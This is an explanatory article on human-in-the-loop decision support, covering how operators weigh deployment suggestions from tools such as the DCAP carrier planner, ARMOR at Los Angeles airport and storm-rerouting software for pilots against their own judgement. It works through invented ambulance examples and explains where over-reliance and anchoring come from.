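# Human-in-the-loop decision support: how operators combine their own judgement with a system's suggestions, and how this fails

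## What human-in-the-loop decision support is

In human-in-the-loop decision support, a computer tool proposes what to do and a person decides whether to do it. Emergency services, police forces, airlines and armies use such tools to place limited resources. The tool's proposal for where, when or how to send them is called a *deployment suggestion*. The *operator* has authority over the decision and can accept, change or reject the suggestion, and no resources move until the operator decides. Operators usually have a plan of their own, or would form one without the tool.

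The phrase "human in the loop" also has wider uses, which cause much confusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, people supply the labels and feedback from which a model learns. Someone who labels photographs for a training set has no decision to approve, so decision support uses the phrase mainly in its authorising sense. That sense now extends to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and stop along the way to ask their users for approval.

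### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define being in the loop causally. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They compare this role to a gate. A person *on* the loop is more like a switch. The process runs by itself, but the person can stop it, alter it or overrule the result. Under full automation, nobody has either role.

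Suppose dispatch software proposes moving two ambulances across a city. It could wait for the dispatcher's approval, or it could send the order after sixty seconds unless the dispatcher objects. The screens might look almost identical in both designs, but if the dispatcher is on the phone to a hospital and does nothing, the ambulances stay where they are in the first design and leave in the second.

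Engineers usually place such designs on a scale of ten levels, which Cummings (2014) sets out in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether. Baum and Laux object that the even numbering hides a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6, where the human goes from approving an action to only being able to stop it. Human-in-the-loop decision support covers levels 2 to 5.

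The term "human in the loop" applies to a particular decision, and one machine may involve several. In Baum and Laux's example of a car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car asks the driver to confirm each one; on the loop for the route, because the car picks it unless the driver overrides it; and neither during emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to intervene. A claim such as "our system keeps a human in the loop" therefore means little until somebody names the decision.

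*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks the gate, where a person approves each decision, as the strongest form of human control but also the slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. The book recommends combining forms of control according to the stakes: people approve individual decisions only where much depends on them, monitor the rest for exceptions, and review overall performance. By that standard, plans for a shift of ambulances or a day of patrols look like good candidates for a gate, since they are few and matter a great deal, while minute-by-minute redeployment is a harder case.

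### The stage at which the tool comes in

Saying who has the last word leaves open how much of the work the tool has already done. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work into four stages, and designers can automate each of them to a different degree:

1. Gathering information. For an ambulance service this means collecting call records, vehicle positions and road conditions.
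2. Analysing it, for instance by forecasting how many calls each district will produce.
3. Selecting a decision, which turns the forecast into an allocation of vehicles.
4. Acting, which means sending the order to the crews.

Deployment suggestions belong to the stage of selecting a decision, when the tool has picked an option but the operator has not. This makes them a stronger intervention than a forecast or score alone. In an example from Baum and Laux, a judge who receives a risk score for a defendant still has to work out what sentence or parole decision fits the case. A dispatcher who receives the suggestion "four ambulances to the North" could accept it by pressing a button.

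The suggestion still depends on the earlier stages. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, stresses in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a support system's output rests on a series of intermediate steps, including a judgement about which data are relevant. An operator who sees only the final allocation relies on all of those choices without seeing them. If the tool counted last year's calls but left out this week's road closures, the operator can't tell from the allocation alone.

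### Why keep the operator at all

There are two common reasons to keep an operator involved even when a tool forecasts better than people do on average and letting it act alone would save the operator's time. The operator may have information the tool lacks, and someone has to answer for the decision.

*Private information* is anything relevant that the operator knows and the tool's model does not contain. Cummings describes an automated route planner that usually finds the quickest path between a start and a goal. If an accident or a storm is missing from its data, that path may be poor or impossible to follow. Cummings calls such algorithms *brittle* because they can account only for the measurable variables that designers judged critical in advance, and no designer can list every effect of weather or every enemy movement. A brittle planner can still be excellent in ordinary conditions.

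Economists and operations researchers build the same idea into their models. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), an algorithm uses its data to make a recommendation to a hiring manager, who combines it with private information that the algorithm can never observe directly. The outcome depends on both the manager's decision and whatever that private information describes. The manager may also want something different from what the designer wants, a complication that discussions of private information often overlook. A manager might override the tool because of a telling interview or out of favouritism, and the override alone does not show which.

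How much is an operator's private information worth? Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, supply a way to put the question exactly. Let v(S) be the value of a source of information S: the amount by which the best possible use of S lowers the expected loss, compared with deciding without any information. If the task is to forecast a number Y and the loss is the squared error, this value is the variance that the source removes, Var(Y) − Var(Y | S). Write H for what the human knows and A for the AI's signal. What the tool adds to the human is then

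v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H).

Amin and colleagues use this quantity to judge a tool as an assistant, since a very accurate tool that repeats what the human already knows adds almost nothing. Swap the letters and the same subtraction gives the case for the operator:

v(H | A) = v(A, H) − v(A).

This is zero when the tool's output already reflects everything useful the operator knows. Experience does not in itself count as private information. A dispatcher with thirty years' experience has none if all they know is patterns in the call records that the tool has also learned. A new recruit who heard about a burst water main on the way to work does have some. Both formulas give an upper limit, reached only if the operator combines the two sources perfectly. An operator who combines them badly can do worse than if they had never seen the suggestion.

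Responsibility is a different reason to keep an operator in the loop, because it applies even if the operator does not improve the forecast. When an ambulance arrives late, someone must be able to explain why it was on the other side of the city, and bear the consequences if the explanation is poor. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists accountability separately from corrective roles, which include correcting errors and correcting for the situation. Contributing private information is also a corrective role.

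European law also relies on a human's presence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take this to require a person in the chain. An article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (September 2025) discusses whether that person's presence implies accountability or is largely symbolic. The EDPS warns against using a human to deflect accountability for what the system does. This is a real danger in deployment work, where an organisation can buy a tool, set the pace at which operators must approve its plans, and then blame the operator who approved them.

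### The assumption of independent judgement

Both reasons assume that the operator actually exercises judgement. Private information improves a plan only if the operator uses it. An operator who signs whatever appears on the screen has decided nothing, and so is a poor person to hold responsible.

Having the power to approve or reject a decision does not ensure that a person judges it independently. Baum and Laux observe that two people in the same causal position can differ completely in how they reach their judgement. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. The judge with the risk score could, by weighing the law and the facts of the case, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not, because the system supplies part of what the surgeon perceives. They treat the difference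 as one of degree, and place somewhere in between an analyst whose intuitions have formed over long exposure to a predictive model. This middle case is a difficult one for deployment tools, because a dispatcher may write down a plan before looking at the suggestion and still be repeating from memory what the tool has suggested many times before.

At the far end, the operator no longer exercises any judgement. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight workers, borrows the image of a gate and concludes that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. The EDPS similarly holds that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Accepting an output for that reason is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated cues instead of checking other available evidence.

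The EDPS illustrates the point with the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, and they frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence than the EDPS suggests, because frequent agreement does not show whether officers deferred to the tool or assessed each case themselves and found that the tool was usually right.

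### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Separating them requires knowing when the tool was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments in which this was known. *Over-reliance* means accepting the tool's advice when it is wrong. *Under-reliance* means rejecting the advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. It requires more than good results, since a person who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate tool will score well without telling good advice from bad.

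A single habit can lead the same person to rely on a system too much in some cases and too little in others. Participants in the experiments of *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tended to give the algorithm's forecast the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. They therefore followed it too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. It is uncertain how far such findings apply to working dispatchers, because the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

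The definitions also treat advice as either right or wrong, which suits a diagnosis better than a plan. A deployment suggestion contains several numbers, some of which may be right and others wrong.

### Eight ambulances, three districts

In an invented example, a dispatcher has 8 ambulances to place in three districts for the evening. The tool forecasts 6 calls in the North, 3 in the Centre and 3 in the South. It divides the ambulances in the same proportions and suggests 4, 2 and 2.

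The dispatcher knows of a festival in the South that is missing from the tool's data, and expects 7 calls there. But their information about the North is out of date, so they expect only 3 calls there, and they expect 2 in the Centre. Their own plan is 2 for the North, 1 for the Centre and 5 for the South.

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool forecasts | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Ambulances the tool suggests | 4 | 2 | 2 |
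| Calls the dispatcher expects | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Ambulances in the dispatcher's own plan | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Calls that come | 6 | 3 | 7 |

The tool and the dispatcher each forecast 12 calls in total, but 16 come in. The tool's forecast is exact for the North and the Centre but 4 calls too low for the South. The dispatcher's is exact for the South but 3 calls too low for the North and 1 too low for the Centre. Accepting the tool's low figure for the South would be over-reliance, and dismissing its exact figure for the North would be under-reliance, so the dispatcher could make both errors in a single plan.

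The dispatcher has to decide before the values in the last row of the table are known. They have two forecasts that disagree in every district, and they are as confident in a mistaken belief about the North as in what they correctly believe about the South.

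## How a tool produces a deployment suggestion

The dispatcher never sees the calculation that produces the suggestion of 4, 2 and 2 ambulances. Deployment tools differ in their mathematics, but most forecast the demand or the threat, score possible plans against an objective, discard plans that break a constraint, search through the rest, and display the best plan they find. Any of these steps can leave something out. The omission may make no difference in ordinary conditions, so it is hard to know in advance where a tool will fail.

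When a launch catapult breaks or an aircraft leaks fuel, a supervisor on an aircraft carrier has to redo the schedule quickly. The Deck operations Course of Action Planner (DCAP), an unusually well-documented tool, proposes a new schedule for the supervisor to approve. Ryan, Cummings and colleagues at MIT presented it in *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (2011). In *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (2013), Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues tested it on a simulated carrier against rules of thumb they had worked out with more than two dozen experienced naval personnel.

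### From forecast to screen

A tool often reduces a forecast to a single number and treats it as certain. Suppose the South of the dispatcher's city produces 2 calls on four evenings out of five and 7 on the fifth, when there is an event. The average is 3, so the tool plans for 3 calls, which never occurs. DCAP handled time in a similar way. Tasks in the simulation took a random length of time, but the planner used averages, and it used an expected arrival time for crew members instead of their actual positions on the deck. Ryan and colleagues think this is probably why, after a catapult failure, the planner's schedules kept the crew active for longer than the rules of thumb did. The difference was small, about a minute for each of the hundred or more people on deck.

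The objective expresses how good a plan is as a number. The ambulance tool might minimise the number of calls per ambulance in the busiest district. With forecasts of 6, 3 and 3 calls, assigning 4, 2 and 2 ambulances is the best plan by this measure, since every district then has 1.5 calls per ambulance. But this formula gives a sprained ankle the same weight as a cardiac arrest and leaves out driving distance.

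DCAP's objective was the sum of all task completion times, each weighted by the aircraft's priority. It did not include a margin of safety, which supervisors also want. In one test, an aircraft waiting to land had a fuel leak. The rules of thumb moved it up 11 places in the landing order, and the planner moved it up 1. The planner's schedule was slightly shorter (54.4 minutes against 55.5) and caused no extra fuel violations, so it was better by those measures. But a supervisor who fears that the leak will get worse would still reject the plan, and the planner has no way to take that concern into account.

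Constraints define which plans the tool treats as possible. A missing constraint may lead the tool to propose a plan that nobody can carry out, and a wrong one makes it discard good plans without anyone knowing. An early version of DCAP had a wrong constraint. In the simulation, a catapult shuts down while anyone is standing inside the warning line around it. The planner treated the catapult as permanently out of action and scheduled every aircraft around it, though the crew member was about to walk on. The designers had foreseen that a catapult might be unavailable, but not for only a few seconds. In the launch scenario used for their first tests, Ryan and colleagues found that the rules of thumb did better than the planner on both total time and collision avoidance, and they attributed the difference to this error.

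The search causes relatively little trouble. DCAP's search stopped after about half a second, and its plans scored within about 2% of the best possible. A standard optimiser needed more than three seconds on the hardest scenario. If the score leaves out something important, that omission matters much more than the 2% shortfall.

A thorough search can make earlier omissions worse, because it favours plans whose drawbacks the model underestimates. In the hardest carrier scenario, 18 aircraft were returning, one of them leaking fuel, while two others needed to launch urgently. The rules of thumb moved the leaking aircraft to the front of the landing order and each aircraft ahead of it back by one place. The planner changed the position of almost every aircraft, because the model left out the small delay that each change caused in the simulation. Together, these delays cancelled the benefit of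 the new order.

Searches also produce ties. If the ambulance station in the North has room for only three vehicles, the plans 3, 3, 2 and 3, 2, 3 score equally well, because both leave the busiest district with 2 calls per ambulance. The tool may pick either. A dispatcher who knows about the festival in the South would strongly prefer one, but can express that preference only if the screen shows both.

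The last step is to display the suggestion. DCAP drew each aircraft's proposed timeline directly beneath its current one, and added a diamond of red and green triangles to show whether aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew and support vehicles would do better or worse. The proposed changes are easy to see, but it is harder to judge whether they are wise, because the triangles come from the same model as the schedule. In the 2011 interface, a supervisor could also ask for a task to start later, but the screen did not yet highlight requests that the planner had failed to meet.

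### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

Attackers choose their targets by looking at where the police are, so a tool that deploys police, unlike one that deploys ambulances, has to forecast how attackers will react to its suggestions. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes such a tool, called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to decide which inbound roads should have vehicle checkpoints, and in November 2007 to assign dog units to terminals. They had previously alternated their checkpoints, so that one active on one day would be inactive the next.

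An invented example shows the problem with alternating. The police have one checkpoint and two roads to cover. Getting through is worth 4 to an attacker on road 1, which leads to a more valuable target, and 1 on road 2. Being caught is worth 0. The attacker can watch the checkpoint for as long as they like before choosing a day and a road.

| Police policy | Attacker's best response | Attacker's average gain |
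|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the roads | Wait for a day when road 1 is open | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin each morning | Use road 1 | 2 |
| Always guard road 1 | Use road 2 | 1 |
| Guard road 1 with 80% probability, otherwise road 2 | Use either road | 0.8 |

The 80% policy is the best available because it gives the attacker the same expected gain on either road (4 × 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8). Any other split raises the expected gain on one road, and the attacker can choose that road. The probabilities have to reflect what each road is worth, since choosing a road by a fair coin does worse than standing on road 1 every day.

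Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before choosing. The policy need not be secret as long as nobody can predict the day's random draw. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes strategies of this kind in which the defender must both randomise and announce the policy.

ARMOR extends the game to several types of attacker, such as terrorists, smugglers and petty criminals. Let x(i) be the probability that the police use checkpoint combination i, and p(t) the probability that the attacker is of type t. If the police use combination i and the attacker chooses road j, the police receive R(t, i, j) and the attacker receives C(t, i, j). Each type of attacker picks the road j(t) that makes the sum of x(i) × C(t, i, j) over all combinations as large as possible, or stays away if that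 is better. Knowing this, the police choose the probabilities x(i) that maximise

Σ p(t) × x(i) × R(t, i, j(t)), summed over all types t and combinations i.

The rewards depend on the type of attacker, the damage an attack by a given road could do, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which falls as traffic gets heavier. The problem grows quickly, and the largest version, for the dog units, had 784 possible police deployments. ARMOR's solver handled it with four types of attacker in under 80 seconds, while an older method could not handle more than two types in 20 minutes.

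The solution is a set of probabilities, and ARMOR then draws a schedule from them. In an example from Pita and colleagues, two checkpoints must be placed on three roads. Roads A and B are valuable and road C is not. The solver might give a probability of 70% to A and B, 15% to A and C, and 15% to B and C. On most days the officers see A and B on the screen, and on other days they see one of the other two pairs.

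The schedule includes C so that nobody can count on C being open. But an officer who asks whether A and C is the best deployment for today will conclude that it isn't, because B matters more than C. An experienced officer's sensible instinct to correct an odd-looking plan is therefore a risk here, though it would not be for a dispatcher.

Officers needed some power to change the schedule because they might have specific intelligence about a particular road. They could set the number of checkpoints, the length of each time slot and the number of days to plan. They could also force a checkpoint at a given time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. ARMOR drew a new schedule that respected these constraints. It warned officers when they forced a combination that had little or no probability in the solution, or forbade one that had a very high probability, but it never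 removed a constraint on its own. Officers could also alter the finished schedule by hand.

Officers were meant to use these options sparingly. If they forbid road C in the example, all the probability shifts to A and B. This does no harm for one morning of roadworks, but if officers do it habitually, C goes from having a checkpoint 30% of the time to never having one, and an attacker who keeps watching will notice. Forbidding C would trigger neither of the warnings just described, because it rules out only two unlikely combinations. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that subtler interactions between officers' constraints and the solution remained unsolved.

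Habitual edits can also make a schedule predictable while barely changing the averages. Suppose the officers in the two-road case always move the checkpoint from road 1 to road 2 when it rains, to avoid the traffic jams on road 1. In a dry city, the checkpoint would still be on road 1 close to 80% of the time over a year. But the attacker can wait for rain and gain 4, as if the police had never randomised. Each edit has a good local reason, so an officer looking at one day's schedule would have no cause to object.

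In calculations with two types of attacker and one checkpoint, ARMOR's schedules scored −1.72 for the police, against −2.11 for a policy that chose every road with equal probability. In another comparison, three dog units on ARMOR's schedule outscored six units assigned uniformly at random. But these scores come from the same reward values that ARMOR optimises, so they mainly confirm that the solver works. In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) claim only that, "assuming the rewards are accurately modeled", ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs. They also varied the mix of attackers and found that the probabilities hardly changed except at the extremes. This is reassuring about one input, but it gives little evidence about the effect of errors in the rewards.

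The field evidence is encouraging but weak. Officers made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, mostly of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car, but Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that the police saw a significant rise in seizures of firearms and drugs and went on using ARMOR for ten years. It also explains that a proper evaluation was difficult because attacks on airports are very rare. The clearest gain may be that the police stopped alternating, which a much simpler tool could also have achieved.

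Other agencies took up the approach. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists a scheduler for US air marshals, in use since 2009, and another for Coast Guard patrols in ports including Boston and New York. The model assumes that attackers watch before they act. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* says the model may not suit stadiums and similar places, where anyone in the crowd could become a threat at any time. It adds that researchers have published little on random strategies for physical security in recent years.

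### Ways of steering a tool

Officers using ARMOR could influence a schedule before it was calculated, by setting constraints, or afterwards, by editing it by hand. Other tools give the operator fewer ways to intervene, or quite different ones. These options determine how information that only the operator has gets into the plan.

In the simplest arrangement, the operator approves or rejects the whole suggestion. This is quick, and it suits suggestions that cannot sensibly be split. But a dispatcher who rejects the suggested deployment of 4, 2 and 2 because of the festival also discards a good forecast for the North.

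Editing the plan directly avoids this. The dispatcher moves one ambulance from the Centre to the South and sends out 4, 1 and 3. But the tool still expects 3 calls in the South, so it will make the same suggestion on the second night of the festival. The dispatcher also has to decide which district should give up an ambulance, which is the sort of calculation the tool is supposed to do.

A third possibility is to change the tool's inputs and run it again. If the dispatcher enters 7 calls for the South, the same objective gives 3, 2 and 3. The tool recalculates the other districts too, and the ambulance comes from the North. This works only if the tool accepts what the operator knows as an input.

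DCAP relied mainly on this kind of input. The supervisor ranked four groups (aircraft in the air, aircraft on deck, crew, and support vehicles) by dragging them onto five levels, and the software turned the ranking into weights in the objective. The supervisor could also mark individual aircraft as priorities and drag their timelines to suggest earlier or later times. For example, a supervisor might want a pilot with a history of shaky landings to land early, to leave time for a second attempt. The model doesn't account for pilots' nerves, but the supervisor can do so by marking the aircraft as a priority. Rerunning the planner also has a drawback, because it may rearrange parts of the schedule that the supervisor was happy with, as it did with the landing order in the hardest scenario.

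Ryan and colleagues compared this arrangement with manual planning. One operator replanned each of three scenarios using only the rules of thumb, and then using DCAP, with 30 simulated runs for each combination. The rules are simple and include changing as little as possible, balancing the work across the deck, and landing true emergencies first. They did better than DCAP on 11 of 17 measures, worse on 3, and the same on 3. On total mission time, each method did better in one scenario, by about a minute, and they tied in the third.

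The score of 11 to 3 is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the differences were small and many of the measures overlap. The person at the controls applied the experts' rules but was not one of the experts. Naval staff judged the simulation realistic, but there were no published data against which to validate it. The test does show how much knowledge was missing from the planner. The experts' rules were based on years of experience of where crews stand and how long it takes to change a landing order, and nobody had to write these things down as constraints.

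In the remaining arrangement, the operator drafts a plan and the tool flags possible problems with it. A dispatcher who enters 2, 1 and 5 would get a warning that the North and the Centre each face 3 calls per ambulance. The tool might also flag the South as having too many ambulances. The dispatcher, who knows about the festival, can dismiss that second warning but still has a reason to check the old information about the North.

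In *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016) describe RADAR, a tool of this kind that they built for commanders fighting fires. They reasoned that a complete model of the world is very hard to supply, so nobody should rely entirely on a plan that a computer generates from one. RADAR works backwards from the goal to find *landmarks*, states that every successful plan must pass through. For example, putting out a small fire requires either big or small fire engines, so having one or the other is a landmark. If the commander's resources make a landmark unreachable, RADAR raises an alert. In one scenario, the commander tries to dispatch big engines, RADAR blocks the order because there are too few, and the commander requests more and completes the plan.

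Landmarks can show that a plan will fail, but not that it is a good one. They also come from a model, and models are usually incomplete. If the model does not include the engines that a neighbouring town has promised by telephone, RADAR will report a shortage that does not exist. If alerts can block an order, the commander cannot overrule the tool when its model is wrong. Of the seven users whom Vadlamudi and colleagues surveyed, four wanted alerts to stop a plan from going out and three wanted only a warning. All seven found the alerts relevant and six felt in control, but nobody measured whether their plans improved.

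Few experiments compare different ways of steering a tool on the same task. Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three interfaces for military planners, who had to match missions with the Tomahawk missiles available on ships and submarines. The first gave planners tables of data to sort, and they did the matching themselves. The second added a button that generated a solution. Planners could choose and rank the search criteria, edit the result by hand, or ignore the button and do the matching themselves. The third, a graphical interface, also generated solutions but offered fewer criteria and hid the underlying data, so planners depended more on the software.

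Twenty US Navy personnel took part, all potential users of such a tool. Overall, they performed about equally well with the first two interfaces and significantly worse with the graphical one. Perhaps more surprisingly, adding an automatic solver did not make the planners measurably better at the task, even though they could steer it, correct it or leave it alone. Cummings and Bruni found that no interface was clearly best across all the measures, and they recommend weighing mission performance against other considerations such as the operator's workload.

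## How operators compare a suggestion with their own plan

When operators receive a suggestion, they have to judge whether it is better than the plan they already had in mind or would have come up with. Many experiments record only the final decision, which reveals little about how people make this comparison. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), in which airline pilots thought aloud while they rerouted flights around storms.

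### Thirty pilots and a bad suggestion

The thirty pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the software and then rerouted four flights. The software showed a map with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. It also calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for up to four routes.

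Layton and colleagues assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the software. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. In the constraints version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version included both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as each flight came up. The computer selected this route to avoid all forecast turbulence and precipitation. Pilots knew they could accept it, keep the original route or develop their own.

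The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was the hard one. Thunderstorms covered a large area, and some were too tall to fly over. The software suggested passing to the east, between two severe storm cells that could grow and close the gap. A route further west was clearly better. The software ranked the eastern route higher only because it treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues had chosen this flight because the software was brittle in this situation.

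One of the ten pilots using the sketching version chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten using the constraints version and four of ten using the automatic version. The sketching pilots never saw the computer's routes, so their column in the table shows how many arrived at the same route unaided.

| Pilots out of ten who | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| chose the computer's route on the first flight | 2 | 9 | 9 |
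| chose the computer's poor route on the third flight | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| worked out routes in more than one direction on the third flight | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| chose the computer's route, or one like it, on the fourth flight | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### Why "overreliance" explains little

The pilots over-relied on the computer in the sense that they followed a wrong suggestion, but they had not accepted it blindly. On the third flight, nine of the ten with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Layton and colleagues think the label "over-reliance" is too shallow to explain why the pilots followed the suggestion, or to help anyone design a better tool.

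One operator began by comparing the computer's suggested route with the original, before he had looked at the weather. He then sketched a route to the west, but saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence over the last third of it. He dropped that route and took the computer's. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route to the one he had chosen.

Several pilots with the automatic version made this mistake. They rejected the alternative because it failed on one criterion, turbulence, a strategy that psychologists call *elimination by aspects*. They then accepted the computer's eastern route because it was the only one left, without weighing the two routes as a whole. Comparing the routes on turbulence alone was bound to favour the eastern one, because the computer had found it by excluding every route with forecast turbulence. The pilots did not test the eastern route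 for its own danger, which was that the storms might grow.

A pilot with the constraints version ran into moderate turbulence on his western route too. He kept the route but raised the altitude of that stretch to avoid the turbulence.

The remaining mistake was that pilots did not ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. They could use the software to explore other "what if" questions, such as how much fuel would remain if they turned north instead of south, but it had no similar tool for testing the forecast. Whether pilots thought of the question themselves depended on how they had built their route. This was clearest in the first flight.

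On that flight, from Portland to Northbrook near Chicago, every pilot went north of a line of storms. The shortest northern route turned towards the destination early and passed close to the storm's forecast position. Pilots who were sketching had to choose their next navigation point there, so they zoomed in, saw how narrow the margin was, and wondered whether the storm might drift. Six of the ten gave the storm more room. Most of the pilots who weren't sketching viewed the computer's complete route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine, and accepted it.

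Both choices were reasonable on the first flight, so the difference did no harm, but it shows that a tool's design can change which questions an expert thinks to ask. Layton and colleagues had not predicted that the sketching pilots would take a wider route here. They admit that, like the pilots with the automatic version, they had not thought enough about the uncertainty in the weather.

### Small groups and missed routes

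The percentages for the hard flight make the evidence look stronger than it is. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same study, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The difference was between four pilots and one, in groups of ten. If five of the twenty pilots were going to choose the poor route whatever software they had, dividing them at random into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. The constraints and automatic versions differ by only one pilot, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether it matters that a suggestion arrives unasked.

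Another problem is that every pilot flew the flights in the same order. The computer's suggestions had been good on the first two, so by the third, pilots with the automatic version had some reason to trust it. The explanation based on what pilots looked at is still plausible, because it rests on the recordings of their reasoning and on the first flight, where the difference between the groups was much too large to be due to chance.

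Pilots without suggestions also made mistakes. On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the storm to the south looked smaller, but the southern route had headwinds and the northern route had tailwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never opened the wind display. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the constraints version. On the hard flight, one sketching pilot went east around the entire storm system and burned 24% more fuel than the western route required.

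The sketching pilot who chose the poor eastern route built it one point at a time, picking whichever next point seemed better locally. He chose the first because it was further from a storm in the west. These choices led him east, into the gap between the two severe cells, and he never went back to compare the eastern and western routes. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Layton and colleagues conclude from this case that making people do more of the work does not guarantee that they will avoid bad plans.

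Hayes, Larson and Ravinder interpret the flight-planning research similarly. The tool improved users' average performance at finding fuel-efficient routes, but occasionally made some users do worse in situations where it was brittle. An airline might reasonably accept that trade-off if a bad route only wastes fuel, but it is harder to accept if a bad route could take a flight between two growing thunderstorms.

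The researchers also ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, described in a companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Dispatchers plan and revise flights from the ground, and their work is closer to that of an ambulance or patrol controller. Drawing on both groups, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) conclude in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* that a suggestion that appears early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives.

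This resembles *anchoring*, in which a number or plan seen early pulls later judgements towards it. Anchoring on a plan can be harder to notice than anchoring on a number. A dispatcher who starts from "four ambulances to the North" may think only about whether the North needs four, and not consider the South. The anchor can also come from the operator. The sketching pilot's first step to the east had a similar effect on the rest of his route.

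### What a fair comparison needs

The pilots who accepted the poor route had compared it with their own using one criterion and one forecast, often without looking closely at the stretch where the routes differed most. A fair comparison would apply the same criteria to both plans, show where they differ, and test each under changed assumptions.

Judging both plans by the same criteria is difficult because the criteria usually come from the tool. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that designers of planners for unmanned vehicles typically also fix the weight of each criterion in advance. If both plans are scored that way, the tool's plan will nearly always rank higher, because the tool searched for the plan with the best score. Both plans also have to be judged on the operator's concerns.

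Operators also differ in what they care about. On the fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the pilots could pass north or south of a single storm. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and took 3 minutes longer, but it was safer because the storm was moving north-east. A third of the pilots thought the added safety was worth the extra fuel and time. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right, and argue that pilots therefore need to be able to build and test their own routes even when the computer makes suggestions.

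To make the differences between plans visible, a display has to show where they diverge at a scale that matters for the decision. A map of the whole country shows that one route goes east and another west, but it may not show that one of them passes through a closing gap. Layton and colleagues propose displaying the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the data to choose between them.

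The dispatcher can test both plans for the 8 ambulances under changed assumptions. The tool forecasts 6, 3 and 3 calls for the three districts, while the dispatcher, allowing for the festival, expects 3, 2 and 7. The table shows how each plan scores under each forecast. The score is calls per ambulance in the busiest district, so lower is better.

| Plan | If the tool's forecast is right | If the dispatcher's forecast is right |
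|---|---|---|
| The tool's suggestion (4, 2, 2) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| The dispatcher's own plan (2, 1, 5) | 3 | 2 |

Each plan performs better under the forecast that produced it. A screen showing only the first column would make the dispatcher's plan look twice as bad as the suggestion, even though it tests both plans the same way. In the second column, the suggestion looks worse by the same margin, 1.5 calls per ambulance.

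The table shows the dispatcher what to find out before choosing a plan, though it doesn't show which plan is better. That depends on whether the festival will really bring 7 calls and whether the North is as quiet as they think, and they can check both by telephone. The pilots could have done something similar by asking how far each storm would have to move before their route became dangerous.

### A display for comparing schedules

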